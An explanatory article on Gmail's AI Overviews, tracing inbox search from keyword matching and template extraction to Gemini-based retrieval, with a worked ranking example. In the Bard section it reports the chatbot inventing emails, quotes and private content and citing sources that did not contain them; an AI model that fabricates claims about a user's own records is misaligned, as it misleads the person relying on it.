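# AI Overviews in Gmail: Asking Questions of an Inbox

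## What do AI Overviews in Gmail do?

AI Overviews in Gmail are short texts that Google's AI writes from a person's email. Some summarize a long conversation when the user opens it. Others answer a question the user types into the Gmail search bar, such as when a flight leaves or what the check-in code for a rental is. Google, whose email service has about three billion users, announced the feature on 8 January 2026 and at first offered it only in English and in the United States. The name comes from the AI-written answers that Google already showed at the top of many web search results.

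Google's announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, gives one example. A user wants to know which plumber sent them a quote for a bathroom renovation last year. Previously, they would have searched for "plumber" or "quote" and opened emails one by one until they found the right one. With an AI Overview, they type the full question in everyday language and Gmail shows an answer.

The search bar shows the prompt "Get answers from Gmail". After the user presses Enter, the ordinary results load while Gmail prepares the overview, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces the future of Gmail with AI Inbox* (2026). The overview then appears above the list of emails as formatted text with the plumber's details. It ends with citations that link to the emails behind the answer. The user can check the details by clicking a citation, which opens the source email, according to Android Authority's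 *Gmail now answers your email questions like Google Search* (2026).

Google picked a case that suits the feature. A plumber's email may never contain the word "plumber" or the word "renovation"; it may have "Estimate" as its subject and a company name at the bottom, and a user who remembers neither has nothing good to type into a keyword search. The case is also an easy one, in that the answer probably sits in a single email and the user will recognize the name on seeing it. (If the plumber quoted over the phone, of course, the mailbox holds nothing to find.)

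### Two functions under one name

Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, a list of the service's AI functions, distinguishes the two kinds of overview. A thread summary condenses one email conversation. An inbox question is one the user asks in ordinary language and Gmail answers from the user's mail.

Thread summaries are for users who have already found the right conversation but don't want to read it all. When someone opens an email with dozens of replies, the key points appear at the top. Users can also click "Summarize this email" to request a summary, or click an arrow to minimize one, according to Google's *Catch up on email threads with AI Overview conversation summaries*. If the thread mentions a task with a due date, the user can click "Remind me" beside it in the overview. The reminder appears at the top of the inbox on the due date and stays there for four days unless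 the user dismisses it.

To answer a question about an inbox, Gmail has to find the relevant emails and then summarize them, and it can make mistakes in either step. A thread summary involves only the second step, because the user has already opened the conversation. Mistakes are also harder to notice in an inbox answer. A user who doubts a thread summary can scroll down and read the whole conversation, but nothing on the screen shows that Gmail failed to find an email.

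Only the ability to ask questions about an inbox was new in January. Thread summaries had been available to paying subscribers since 2025, according to Whitwam's *Google announces AI Overviews in Gmail search, experimental AI-organized inbox* (2026), and the January announcement made them free. *Google Rolls Out Gmail ‘AI Summaries’ to 1B+ Users Worldwide* (eWeek, 2026) reports that the summaries began to reach free accounts around the world in June. Asking questions about an inbox still requires a paid plan.

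The same day, Google made Help Me Write and Suggested Replies free for everyone. Help Me Write, an existing tool, drafts emails, and Suggested Replies offers one-click responses in the user's style. Google also launched Proofread, which checks grammar and tone, and previewed AI Inbox, a page of to-dos and topics that went to a group of testers first.

### Where an answer comes from

Gemini, Google's family of large language models, writes the overviews. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, and that one ability is enough for summarizing, translating and answering questions.

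Training on public text gives such a model no information about one person's bathroom. If it is given only the plumber question, it may reply that it doesn't have that information, or it may produce a name that sounds like a plumbing firm, because a plausible name is a likely continuation of the sentence. A statement that a model's sources don't support is called a hallucination, and it reads as smoothly as a true one.

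The usual remedy is to supply the documents along with the question. According to Google's help page *Get an AI Overview in Gmail search*, Gmail first finds the most relevant emails and then generates the overview from the information in them. Finding the emails is called retrieval, and making the model answer from them rather than from what it learned in training is called grounding.

For the plumber question, retrieval might return the quote, the user's reply to it and an unrelated message from a tile shop. The model receives the text of these emails along with the question, and has to pick out the plumber's name and ignore the tile shop's message. If retrieval misses the quote, even a good model can at best report that the emails it received don't contain the answer.

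Google promotes the feature by emphasizing that it draws on the user's own material. Blake Barnes, Gmail's head of product, told reporters that users "don't want a generic assistant". *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) reports that Barnes cited a Google survey in which 85% of users thought AI in Gmail was most helpful when it tailored its responses using their content. This finding concerns users' preferences and doesn't show whether the answers are right.

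Launch-day coverage was cautiously hopeful that AI Overviews would be more accurate in Gmail than in web search, where they had a poor reputation for accuracy. Android Authority reasoned that the model has less room to hallucinate in an inbox because it draws only on the user's email. Whitwam thought that grounding answers in email could make errors less likely, but qualified this with "Maybe."

The argument seems right but incomplete. An answer drawn from the web can pick up a joke or a falsehood from a stranger's page, and a mailbox presumably holds fewer of those, though it does hold spam. But many mistakes need no outside material. Suppose two plumbers quoted for the job, or one plumber quoted twice and the second price replaced the first. If the overview gives the wrong price, its citation still leads to a real email containing that price, so the user will catch the error only if they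 know there was another quote to look for.

On its help page for thread summaries, Google warns that Gemini features may suggest inaccurate information and tells users not to rely on them as medical, legal or financial advice.

### Which Gemini model?

Which Gemini model answers inbox questions is less clear than most of the reporting suggested. In its January announcement, Google credited Gemini 3, then its current generation of models, with "many of these improvements" but didn't list which ones. About inbox questions, the company wrote only that it uses Gemini to generate the answer.

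9to5Google reported that Gemini 3 powers AI Inbox and all the other features announced that day, which is a broader claim than Google made. Whitwam tied only Proofread to the largest Gemini 3 models. Some version of Gemini 3 probably answered inbox questions at launch, though this is a guess, and "Gemini 3" covers several models of different size and ability.

Google has also released newer models. In October 2026 it began offering Gemini 4 Argon to paying subscribers through the Gemini app and AI Mode, the conversational version of its web search, according to *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026). Gemini 4 Hydrogen followed in November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks and for agentic workflows, which are jobs a model carries out over many steps. A fast, cheap model would suit a search bar, where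 people expect an immediate reply, but that doesn't show that Gmail uses Hydrogen.

Google's *Search faster and smarter with AI Overviews in Gmail search* (2026), the April post that announced inbox questions for work accounts, doesn't name the model behind the overviews. Google (2026) also didn't name one in November, when it extended thread summaries to all adult users of Google Workspace, its suite of apps for organizations. So the results of a test of Gemini 3 from early 2026 may not apply to the model that answers an inbox question in December.

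### What to ask, and what to search for instead

The help page sorts inbox questions into three groups: getting answers, summarizing, and extracting details. For getting answers, Google suggests asking when the next appointment is or whether a customer has replied about a sale. Its summarizing examples are an upcoming trip and outstanding invoices from vendors. Its examples of extracting details include finding the tracking number for a laptop or the confirmation number for tomorrow's flight.

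These groups overlap a good deal. For example, Google files a check-in code under answers, but it is as much a detail as a tracking number. Grouping requests by how many emails the answer depends on is more useful. A tracking number is normally in one email, which the user can check with one click. A trip summary has to combine a flight, a hotel and perhaps a rental car, each from a different sender, and it may be incomplete even if everything in it is correct.

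Identifying outstanding invoices is harder still, because Gmail needs to find every invoice and every sign of payment. If it misses one receipt, a paid bill looks unpaid. The question about the customer has a similar problem. Gmail can support "Yes, on Tuesday" by pointing to an email, but a "no" may only mean that the search missed one.

Questions with words like "next" and "latest" are also difficult to answer because a later email often overrides an earlier one. For example, when an airline moves a flight, the mailbox contains two departure times, both from genuine emails.

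Google's workplace examples tend to be difficult questions. In the April post, Google suggests asking which invoices to one supplier are paid and which are still open, or what milestones a team agreed on for a project, and it promises answers that draw on several conversations. The feature would save the most time on questions like these, because the user would otherwise have to read all the threads, but checking the answer properly still means reading much of the same material.

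An overview appears only if the user has turned on smart features, the settings that let Gmail use the contents of the mailbox for automated functions, and has an eligible plan in an eligible country. TuttoAndroid's *Le panoramiche IA nella ricerca di Gmail sono disponibili per tutti* (2026) reports that since September 2026 the eligible countries have included most of the world for users who have Gmail in English, but not for personal accounts in Europe or Japan. Even when these conditions are met, a search may return only the ordinary list. Google says overviews work best with natural language and advises anyone who doesn't get one to try a more descriptive phrase or a specific question, though its help page doesn't specify how descriptive the phrase must be. Users can mark an overview as a good or bad suggestion with buttons below or beside it.

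Gmail does not show an AI Overview when a search includes an operator, which is a typed filter such as `from:`, for mail from one sender, or `is:unread`, for unopened mail. Experienced Gmail users type operators out of habit, and anyone who puts `from:` and a plumber's address before a question will get a list of emails and no answer.

Restricting the model to emails from one sender or a range of dates would be an obvious safeguard, but Gmail's search bar doesn't let users combine search operators with a question. Users can write "last year" in the question, as in Google's example, but unlike an operator, the phrase isn't guaranteed to filter emails exactly.

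Users therefore still need ordinary search for many tasks. It shows them every email from one person or everything still unread, in a list they can archive, label or delete in bulk. They can also use it when no overview appears, and it is the obvious place to check an answer that looks wrong. Someone disputing a plumber's final bill still needs ordinary search to find the whole correspondence, by typing from: and the plumber's address. The April post promises an end to searching the inbox for scattered details, and that may well be true for a detail such as a tracking number.

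## What could people ask their mailbox before 2026?

For its first eight years, Gmail could do little more than show people which emails contained a given word. In 2012, Google's web search engine began using people's Gmail to answer a short list of questions about flights, parcels and bookings. From 2023, users could ask their mailbox any question, but the early answers were often wrong.

### Keyword search

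Google launched Gmail on 1 April 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage per account. According to Fortune (2024), that was enough for about 13,500 emails, compared with 30 to 60 on rival services. Kee (2007), in *Welcome to the Official Gmail Blog*, wrote that the aim was for people never to have to delete mail and always to be able to find the right message. Someone with thousands of emails has to search for a message because there are too many to scroll through.

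Google promised in its Gmail launch release, which Search Engine Journal reprinted, that users could search all the mail they had ever sent or received with "keywords or advanced search features". A keyword search only matches words, so a user who types "boiler" gets the emails that contain "boiler", newest first. Operators such as `from:` narrow the list.

The method is crude but predictable. An empty list means no email in the search contains that word, although many may be about the subject. As with the plumber's quote, the user has to guess the sender's words and then read the emails to find the answer. Typing "when does my flight leave" searched for emails containing those words, and an airline's confirmation might well have contained "departs" instead of "leave".

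### Flights and parcels

Google first tried to read people's email for them in its web search engine, not in Gmail. On 8 August 2012, it opened a limited trial in which people could sign up to see information from their Gmail beside their web results (Associated Press, *Google to include people's Gmail in search results*, 2012).

Google's *Building the search engine of the future* gives two examples. Someone planning a biking trip to Tahoe might see friends' emails about trails and restaurants to the right of the web results, but would still have to read them. Someone who typed "my flights" would see their upcoming trips on the results page without opening the confirmation emails. Google was still working on the flights display when it announced the trial.

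*Find your stuff faster in Gmail and Search* (Moolenaar, 2012) reports that in October 2012 Google added Drive files and Calendar entries to its search results, and also showed the combined results in Gmail's search box. The trial was available only in English and for @gmail.com addresses.

Google made the feature generally available to English-speaking users in the United States in August 2013. *Just ask Google for your flights, reservations, package delivery info and more* (Livne, 2013) lists what people could type or say. "My hotel" brought up the hotel's name and address, and "my purchases" showed the status of current orders. "What are my plans for tomorrow?" gathered flights, hotels, restaurant bookings and events into one summary. Google Now, the company's assistant at the time, had already offered this sort of information for more than a year.

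When someone asked "Is my flight on time?", Google showed the flight's live status, presumably by taking the flight number from the email and looking it up elsewhere. Because the answer didn't rely on mail alone, it could be right even when the confirmation email was out of date.

But Google had to build each kind of answer in advance. It had decided parcels were worth the work, so people could ask about a parcel, but it had built nothing for questions about plumbers.

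### How Google got the answers out of the mail

A program can answer "When is my flight?" without understanding an email if it has a record with a field for the departure time and some way to fill it in.

A company can label the details in its emails with markup, code that the reader never sees. Google's guide for senders, *Get started*, uses a conference ticket as its example. The customer sees an ordinary confirmation with the reservation number IO12345. The markup labels IO12345 as the reservation number, John Smith as the person who booked, and the Moscone Center as the venue, so Google can copy these values without interpreting any prose.

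(The example also shows, apparently by accident, how this can go wrong. The hidden label has the event starting at 8:30 and the visible text of the marked-up email has it starting at 8:00. A program that relies on the label will be half an hour away from what the customer reads.)

Most senders don't add markup. *Anatomy of a Privacy-Safe Large-Scale Information Extraction System Over Email* (Sheng, Tata and colleagues, 2018) reports that markup has very high precision but extremely low recall, meaning that it is nearly always right but missing from most of the relevant mail. The paper describes Juicer, a Google system that extracted the same kind of information without the sender's help and served over a billion Gmail users daily.

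Machines generate more than 90% of all email, and businesses produce nearly all of theirs by filling in the blanks of a fixed template. Juicer depends on this repetition. Two customers' shipping notices, for example, differ in little besides the name, address, product and tracking number. If a program can work out where the blanks are, it can read their contents in every copy.

In advance, Google took a random 0.5% of the emails from the previous 90 days and grouped those that seemed to share a template. One method matched emails by sender and subject line, with a wildcard for the part that changes, so "Your order of … has shipped!" counted as one template for any product. Another method compared the layout of the emails' code.

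Classifiers, which were small neural networks, then labeled the emails in each cluster as bills, hotel bookings or something else. For hotel bookings, a simple program marked every date in each email, and another classifier scored how likely each date was to be the check-in date, mainly from the words around it. Because the emails in a cluster shared a layout, Juicer could average the scores for each position on the page across many emails. If a position scored well, it became the rule for finding the check-in date in that template.

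When a new email arrived, Juicer looked up the matching template and copied the text from the positions given in its rules, which took far less computation than running the neural networks. Averaging across many emails also made the results more accurate, since a mistake on one email had little effect. If any required field was missing, perhaps because the hotel chain had redesigned its emails, Juicer discarded the other fields and produced nothing.

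Even so, Juicer had trouble telling similar emails apart. To answer questions like "When is my electric bill due?" it extracted the amount and due date from bills. Google had people check a sample of the templates that Juicer had labeled as bills and that Google's older tools didn't already cover. Only 66.8% of the templates grouped by layout were bills, compared with 76.2% of those grouped by sender and subject. In one case, Juicer had mislabeled an account balance statement, which also contains a date and a sum of money. Extraction of hotel bookings, which was still in development, had a similar problem with advertising. A promotion for a weekend in Cancun, with check-in on Friday and check-out on Monday, contains nearly all the information in a real booking.

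Juicer also missed some emails that Google's older tools could already read. It had working rules for 58.7% of the bills and 38.2% of the hotel bookings among them, so Sheng and colleagues present it as a complement to those tools. It did find many templates that the older tools had missed.

### Why a plumber's quote was out of reach

If a plumber wrote, "Hi, I can do the bathroom for 4,200 including the shower tray, and could start on the 12th," Juicer could not extract the price or the start date.

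The plumber sent the email to one customer, but Juicer kept a template only if enough emails to enough different users shared it. Sheng and colleagues explain that this rule was meant to keep the system from revealing anything personal, and that nobody on the team could view any single email. The rule was intended to exclude text like a handwritten quote. Google drew its training examples from templates, so personal emails were missing from the training data too.

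Quotes from a plumber who used popular invoicing software might have been easier to process, since thousands of tradespeople's quotes would then look alike. But a developer would still have had to create a category for quotes, with its own fields and training examples. The paper's three case studies cover bills, commercial offers and hotels, not quotes.

Markup wouldn't have helped with the plumber's quote either. Google's *Unlock the power of your emails with schema.org* lists the kinds of email that Gmail can highlight using markup, which include invoices but not quotes. To register, a sender must also have a history of sending a high volume of mail, which Google puts at around a hundred emails a day to Gmail for at least a few weeks, and few plumbers send that many.

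Google later moved Gmail's extraction from hand-built rules to learned models. *Migrating a Privacy-Safe Information Extraction System to a Software 2.0 Design*, by Sheng, Vo and colleagues, describes how the output of the old rules was used to train the models that replaced them. The new system made fewer mistakes, missed less, needed much less code and could work across languages. But because it learned from what the rules extracted, it presumably filled the same kinds of fields.

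### Bard and the inbox

On 19 September 2023 Google connected Bard, its chatbot at the time, to Gmail, Drive and several other services through what it called Extensions. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) suggested planning a trip to the Grand Canyon by having Bard search Gmail for the dates that worked for everyone. A large language model can read a friend's sentence like "I can do the 14th but not the weekend after", even though it follows no template and has no markup. In principle, a user could now ask for the plumber's quote too.

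Reporters immediately tried asking Bard about their email. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, whose column Jordan News republished, told Bard to analyze all of his Gmail and name his biggest psychological issues. Bard replied that Roose worried about the future, and cited an email in which he had supposedly written that he was "afraid of failing". When Roose asked to see it, Bard quoted a message about reading a book on Elon Musk and linked to a newsletter that reviewed a Musk book. The newsletter didn't contain the quoted words, and Roose had never written such an email.

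That was a strange request, and Roose found that Bard could do simpler tasks, such as summarizing an email. But Platformer's *How Google taught AI to doubt itself* describes failures on more ordinary requests. Asked for the oldest email in a 20-year correspondence with a friend, Bard returned one from 2021. Asked which messages might need a prompt response, it suggested spam about printer ink. Bard had just gained a button for checking its statements against the web, but Platformer found no such button for answers drawn from a user's own documents.

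The most useful test came from a small newsletter, pnote.eu's *My circus, my monkeys*. Below each answer, Bard listed the emails it had used, never more than five in this test. The newsletter guessed that Bard turned the question into an ordinary Gmail search and gave the model the top five results.

This is an outsider's inference, but it would explain why Bard could miss the oldest email in 20 years of correspondence, since a search that returns five emails has no particular reason to include it. A question about "all of my Gmail" would also draw on only five emails. If a user asked what needed following up, the newsletter warned, there could be 200 unanswered emails that Bard had never looked at. If Bard relied on keyword search, it also had the old problem of guessing the sender's words, although a language model can at least try "estimate" when the user types "quote".

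Listing its sources didn't stop Bard from making things up, either. In pnote.eu's *Fact or fiction*, Bard searched for embarrassing content and reported a friend's question about sexual health, an angry draft to an ex-partner and a private photo, all of which it had invented. The five emails it listed as sources were a newsletter about writing, a boarding pass, two train notifications and a hotel booking.

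Juicer could answer only a few kinds of question and produced nothing when a required field was missing, while Bard would try to answer anything but sometimes invented an email when information was missing. A traveler looking for a flight time would have been better off with Juicer, the older system.

These accounts don't establish an error rate, because they come from a few people who tried Bard within days of its release, partly with prompts they expected to be difficult. Jack Krawczyk, who ran Bard, told Roose that Extensions was mostly limited to retrieving and summarizing information, and that "trial and error" was still necessary. VentureBeat tried dozens of prompts over the following week and was also disappointed, though mostly with apps other than Gmail. An analyst quoted by TechTarget thought the issue was whether the tool would "pull the right stuff", a question more about retrieval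 than writing.

The results are also old, since they concern PaLM 2, the language model Bard used in September 2023. Google began replacing PaLM 2 with Gemini that December and renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024.

### Gemini inside Gmail, and a better list

In June 2024 Google added Gemini to Gmail as a side panel for paying customers. They could ask it to summarize a thread or find a detail in their inbox or Drive files. In August Google began bringing questions to the Gmail phone app, first on Android. Users no longer had to leave their mail for a separate chatbot, but they had to open Gemini because the search bar still returned only a list of emails.

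Gmail used to list search results in date order, so a search for a common word could bury an important email under newer ones. On 20 March 2025, Google announced relevance ranking for personal accounts, according to Android Authority's *Gmail search is getting smarter so you can find emails faster* (2025). Google's *Gmail's upgraded search results help you find the emails you want, faster* lists recency, the emails a user clicks most and the people they write to often among the factors. Users could switch back to "most recent". Google extended the ranking to business accounts by the end of June (Google, 2025).

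These three factors help someone who has lost track of a message from a colleague, but they all count against the plumber's quote, which arrived last year from a stranger and which the user probably opened only once or twice. Google's list of factors isn't complete, and the words in the email presumably still mattered a good deal. But date order and a search operator may have worked better for finding something old and obscure.

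In May 2025, Google began automatically showing summary cards above long English conversations in the Gmail phone app. Paying users previously had to tap a button to get a summary. The cards were the direct predecessors of the 2026 thread summaries. At the end of 2025, a subscriber trying to find the plumber they used last year could ask Gemini in the side panel or search by keyword.

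## How does Gmail turn a question into an answer?

Google's help page says that Gmail finds the relevant emails and then writes the overview from them. Google has published little else about how the feature works in personal accounts, but it has described the search in work accounts in more detail. Researchers have also published experiments on ranking in Gmail search. Anything beyond these sources is inference from how such systems usually work.

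### An index of every email

At the launch briefing, Barnes told reporters, "We scour every email in your inbox," according to TechBriefly. Gmail can search every email because it has an index. Gemini then almost certainly reads only the few emails that the search picks out, rather than the whole mailbox.

An email index works much like the index at the back of a book. When a message arrives, the mail service adds it to a list for each word it contains, so the list for "bathroom" holds every email containing that word. Someone who searches for "bathroom quote" gets the emails on both lists. The search can cover a whole mailbox in a fraction of a second because the service did the slow part, going through the text, when each message arrived. Google hasn't published the design of Gmail's current index, but search engines have worked this way for decades.

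A language model has to process all the text it receives before it can write the first word of an answer, and it can take in only so much at once, a limit called its context window. A mailbox of 50,000 emails averaging 150 words would contain 7.5 million words. *Workspace Intelligence*, Google's white paper for business customers, explains that fetching all the available data isn't feasible because it would overwhelm the context window and cause unacceptable delays. The paper is about work accounts, but a large personal mailbox runs into the same limits.

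So Barnes's remark applies to the index but not to the model, because Gmail can search an email and still leave it out of the handful that Gemini reads. Google hasn't said how many emails that is. In the newsletter's 2023 tests, Bard never listed more than five, but today's models can take in far more text.

Barnes also told reporters that the model "relies solely on your email" to write its response. He presumably meant that the facts in the answer come from the email, since the model also needs its training to recognize that an estimate is a kind of quote.

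It's also unclear whether the overview draws on the same search results shown below it. A heading on the help page describes "an AI Overview of your search results", which suggests that it does, though this may be loose wording. If it does, the top few results are a good guide to what Gemini read. If Gmail runs a separate search for the overview, the list is a more useful check on the overview, because the two searches won't always miss the same email.

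The help page also doesn't mention attachments, though many tradespeople send a quote as a PDF with one line of email on top. Google's *Privacy, Security, Data Governance, & Compliance White Paper* (2025) refers to "files, emails, and attachments" that Gemini uses to generate content in work accounts, so Gemini can evidently read some attachments there. That doesn't establish that Gmail searches inside PDFs when someone asks a question about their inbox.

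### Four phases in a work account

In April 2026 Google announced Workspace Intelligence, a system that finds context for Gemini across an organization's Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive. Google's *Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls* (2026) came out on the same day as the post announcing inbox questions for work accounts. In its privacy hub for organizations, Google warns administrators that stopping the system from searching an app may limit features like Gmail AI Overviews.

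Google's brochure on Workspace Intelligence divides its work into four phases: it plans, searches, digs deeper and organizes.

**Planning** means working out what the user wants and where to look for it. The brochure describes a coordinator that decides which folders to check and which people might have the answer. One of the sample questions in Google's April post is "What are the performance improvements Owen mentioned?" A keyword search would look for the word "mentioned", which Owen probably never wrote. A planner could instead treat Owen as a colleague and look for messages from him about making something faster. If there are two Owens, it could consult what Google calls its knowledge graph, a map of how the people, projects and files in an organization relate to each other. (Google doesn't work through this example itself, so the details are a guess.)

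**Searching** covers many sources, including email, calendar, files and meeting notes. According to the white paper, Google used to need separate, slow systems for email, documents and chat, but can now rank all three together in a single pass. The system can also search the web.

In a work account, it is hard to tell whether an inbox question draws only on email. The help page describes overviews as based on the user's emails, but Google said in its April announcement that all generative AI tasks in Workspace will draw on data from Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive. An employee who asks Gmail for a project's milestones might get an answer from emails alone, or one that also uses a planning document in Drive. The citations should show which sources the answer used.

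**Digging deeper** happens when the first search doesn't find enough. The brochure's example is a search for recent updates from a particular project leader. This phase probably matters most for questions like the one in Google's April post about which invoices to Sandbox Supplies are paid and which are outstanding. The first search might find six invoices and four payment confirmations, and the next could look for the two missing confirmations by invoice number. But a later search can only target gaps that show up in the earlier results, and if the first search misses a seventh invoice, those results may not show that it exists.

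Each extra round of searching also takes time. Google aims to respond within a few seconds, and the white paper describes the design as a balance between completeness and speed. Small, specialized models direct the search so that it can fetch the most critical items, which Google calls "golden artifacts", in the first round. That works well for finding a tracking number, but the invoice question depends on a dozen ordinary emails, and a system tuned for speed may stop before finding them all.

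**Organizing** means cleaning up the results, scoring them and compressing them to fit the context window. For example, the brochure mentions removing messy email chains and extra links. Email needs this more than most text because a reply often includes a copy of everything before it, so the first message in a conversation of ten may appear ten times. Deleting the copies saves a lot of room, but sometimes a copy is the only version in the user's mailbox, as when a partner forwards a plumber's quote with "see below" at the top. Google doesn't explain how the system would distinguish such a copy from clutter.

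Workspace Intelligence also uses recent activity to choose among similar matches. In the white paper's example, someone asks for "the latest project matrix" when several files would fit. If they were reading one of them and discussing it in a chat five minutes ago, that file gets a significant boost. This will often pick the right file for work in progress, but it could also favor an old version that the person opened only to compare with the new one. It also doesn't help someone find a quote from last year.

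Google has not shown that personal accounts work the same way. The white paper and the brochure are sales documents for organizations, and the privacy hub applies only to qualifying Workspace editions. Paying individuals could also ask questions of their inboxes more than three months before Google announced Workspace Intelligence. Maintaining two unrelated search systems for Gmail would be odd, so the personal and Workspace versions probably have much in common. But a personal mailbox has no organization to map, so Google may well use a simpler search there.

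### Matching words and matching meanings

Keyword search usually gives more weight to rare words when ranking emails, since "plumber" narrows the results far more than "year" does. This works well for names and tracking numbers, but the user still has to guess which words the sender used.

To get around this, a search engine can use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A neural network produces them and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar numbers. Google's white paper confirms that Workspace Intelligence uses embeddings and generates them in the background. When a question arrives, the system presumably only has to compute an embedding for the question and compare it with the stored ones.

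The white paper's example is a search for "Q3 revenue projections" that finds a document called "Fall Financial Estimates", although the two phrases share no words. The example also shows the method's weakness, because the document may cover the wrong quarter. In a calendar year, the third quarter ends on 30 September, when fall has barely begun. The document would fit the search at a company whose financial year starts in April. Embeddings are good at finding texts on the same subject but less reliable at telling one quarter, invoice or flight from the next.

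The usual way to compare two embeddings is to treat each as an arrow from the same starting point and take the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles, which for the kind of arrows used here means the texts have nothing in common. To calculate it, a program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. Google hasn't said which measure Gmail uses.

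An invented example with only three numbers per text, where real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, shows how the two methods can disagree. Suppose the plumber question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0). Very roughly, the first number stands for plumbing, the second for bathroom renovation and the third for everything else, though the numbers in a real embedding rarely have meanings that anyone could name. The mailbox contains three emails:

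- Email A has the subject "Estimate for the main bath" and the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0). It shares no keyword with the question, leaving aside words like "for" and "the".
- Email B is a newsletter about trends in bathroom renovation, with the embedding (0, 0.6, 0.8). It shares "bathroom" and "renovation".
- Email C is a reminder to call the plumber about a dripping tap, with the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6). It shares "plumber".

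Keyword matching ranks the newsletter first, the tap second and the estimate last, so the email that the user wants comes bottom.

All the arrows in this example have a length of 1, so dividing by their lengths is unnecessary. The cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96 for the estimate, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the tap reminder, and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the newsletter. Embeddings therefore rank the estimate first and the newsletter last.

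Searching by embeddings alone works badly for tracking numbers, so many systems also run a keyword search and merge the results. A common method is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each email 1 / (60 + its rank) points from each list and adds them up. The constant 60 is customary and keeps first place from counting too much, since first place earns only about 3% more points than third.

| Email | Shared keywords | Keyword rank | Cosine | Embedding rank | Fused score |
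|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the estimate | 0 | 3 | 0.96 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 = 0.032266 |
| B, the newsletter | 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.032266 |
| C, the tap reminder | 1 | 2 | 0.64 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.032258 |

The estimate and the newsletter tie, with the tap reminder just behind. The fusion uses only ranks, so it ignores that the estimate's cosine similarity was far higher than the newsletter's. If Gemini receives both emails, it has to identify which one answers the question. If there were room for only one, the user might get an answer drawn from the newsletter.

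The example also somewhat favors the estimate by ranking email A third in the keyword list, even though A matches none of the keywords. Many search engines would leave A off that list, which would reduce its score to 1/61, or about 0.016, and put it last. There is no public evidence that Gmail uses this formula, but any way of combining the two searches involves deciding how much a missing keyword should lower an email's rank.

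### Ranking emails a second time

Search engines often follow this first pass with a slower, more thorough one called re-ranking. The first pass has to use little computation per message because it covers the whole mailbox, and it relies on embeddings the system made before the user asked the question. A re-ranker processes the question together with each of the best candidates, perhaps a hundred, and can take more evidence into account. In the example, it might promote the estimate because it contains a price and comes from someone the user replied to. The scoring in Workspace Intelligence's organizing phase is probably a form of re-ranking.

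Google's published research gives a better idea of how a program can learn to rank email. *TF-Ranking* (2018) describes a Google software library for training ranking models and tests several of them on search logs from Gmail. When a user typed a query into the search box, Gmail showed five results and recorded which one, if any, the user clicked. The researchers treated a click as a sign that the email was relevant and trained the models to put such emails higher. (The five results were presumably the suggestions that drop down under the box, since the full results page stayed in date order until 2025.)

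The models relied partly on short runs of words and characters in the query and in the emails' subject lines. Runs of characters help because related words such as "renovation" and "renovating" share most of their letters. To protect privacy, the researchers kept only runs that appeared in the data of more than a set number of users. Much the same precaution kept handwritten emails out of Juicer, and it has a similar drawback here. A model trained this way can learn that people who search for "flight" tend to open emails with "itinerary" in the subject, but not anything about the name of a plumbing firm with a dozen customers. Ordinary keyword matching can still find that name.

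Later papers tried to improve such models, though they don't show what Gmail does today. *Separate and Attend in Personal Email Search* (Meng, Karimzadehgan and colleagues, 2019) used neural attention, in which a network learns how much weight to give to different inputs. *Leveraging User Behavior History for Personalized Email Search* (2021) found that a neural ranking model did significantly better when it also used a person's earlier searches.

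Clicks are also an imperfect guide to which emails answer a question. People click results partly because they are near the top of the list, so a model that learns from clicks can repeat the old ranking's mistakes unless its designers correct for this. The emails someone opens may also differ from the emails that contain the answer. Someone checking their unpaid invoices might need eight emails and click on two. If an overview answers the question, the user may not click on anything. Google collects ratings through the "Good suggestion" and "Bad suggestion" buttons, but a user who never learns that Gmail missed an invoice has no reason to press "Bad suggestion".

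### Writing the answer

After the search, Gmail puts together a prompt, the text the model receives. For work accounts, Google's 2025 white paper confirms that the prompt includes the user's request and the relevant content from Workspace. The prompt very likely also includes instructions from Google, such as to keep the answer short and stick to the emails. It very likely lists the sender, subject and date of each message too. Without the dates, the model couldn't tell which of two prices came later.

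In work accounts, Google automatically keeps Gemini away from content it has identified as malicious, such as spam and phishing. A hostile email that the filters miss could still get into the prompt. If a genuine quote landed in the spam folder by mistake, Gemini presumably can't use it.

The model then writes the overview. If the prompt contains both the estimate and the newsletter, a current model should have little trouble choosing the estimate, which includes a price and a company's name. The newsletter contains the right words but no offer to work on the user's bathroom.

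Even so, Email A never mentions a plumber, so Gemini has to infer that a company pricing work on a bath is one. It could equally be a tiler. A tiler's estimate for the same room would have a very similar embedding, so the search might well return both. The body of the email may show which it is by mentioning pipes or grout. If it doesn't, the best answer would name both companies and make clear that either could be the plumber, but a model may simply pick one.

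Google tests for this sort of mistake before users see it. *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, according to Barnes, the company relies heavily on sets of test cases to make sure that what the model writes stays grounded in facts. For Workspace Intelligence, Google says it uses automated AI evaluations with synthetic data, meaning invented emails and files, so that nobody has to look at customers' own. Testers know what an invented mailbox contains, so they can easily score an answer, but it may be tidier than a real mailbox that has built up over many years.

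Such tests measure how the system performs in general and don't check the answer a particular user gets. The 2025 white paper does list filters that run on each request and response in work accounts, including filters for blocked phrases, language and unsafe content. Judging by their names, none checks the response against the emails for accuracy. Google may have added such a check since then, or may describe it elsewhere under another name.

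### When is "last year"?

In the plumber example from Google's announcement, the user asks about a quote from "last year", but the caption describes finding quotes "from a year ago". These phrases can refer to different dates. When Google published the post on 8 January 2026, "last year" could mean any time in 2025, including two weeks earlier. A quote from December 2024 was about a year old but didn't arrive in 2025.

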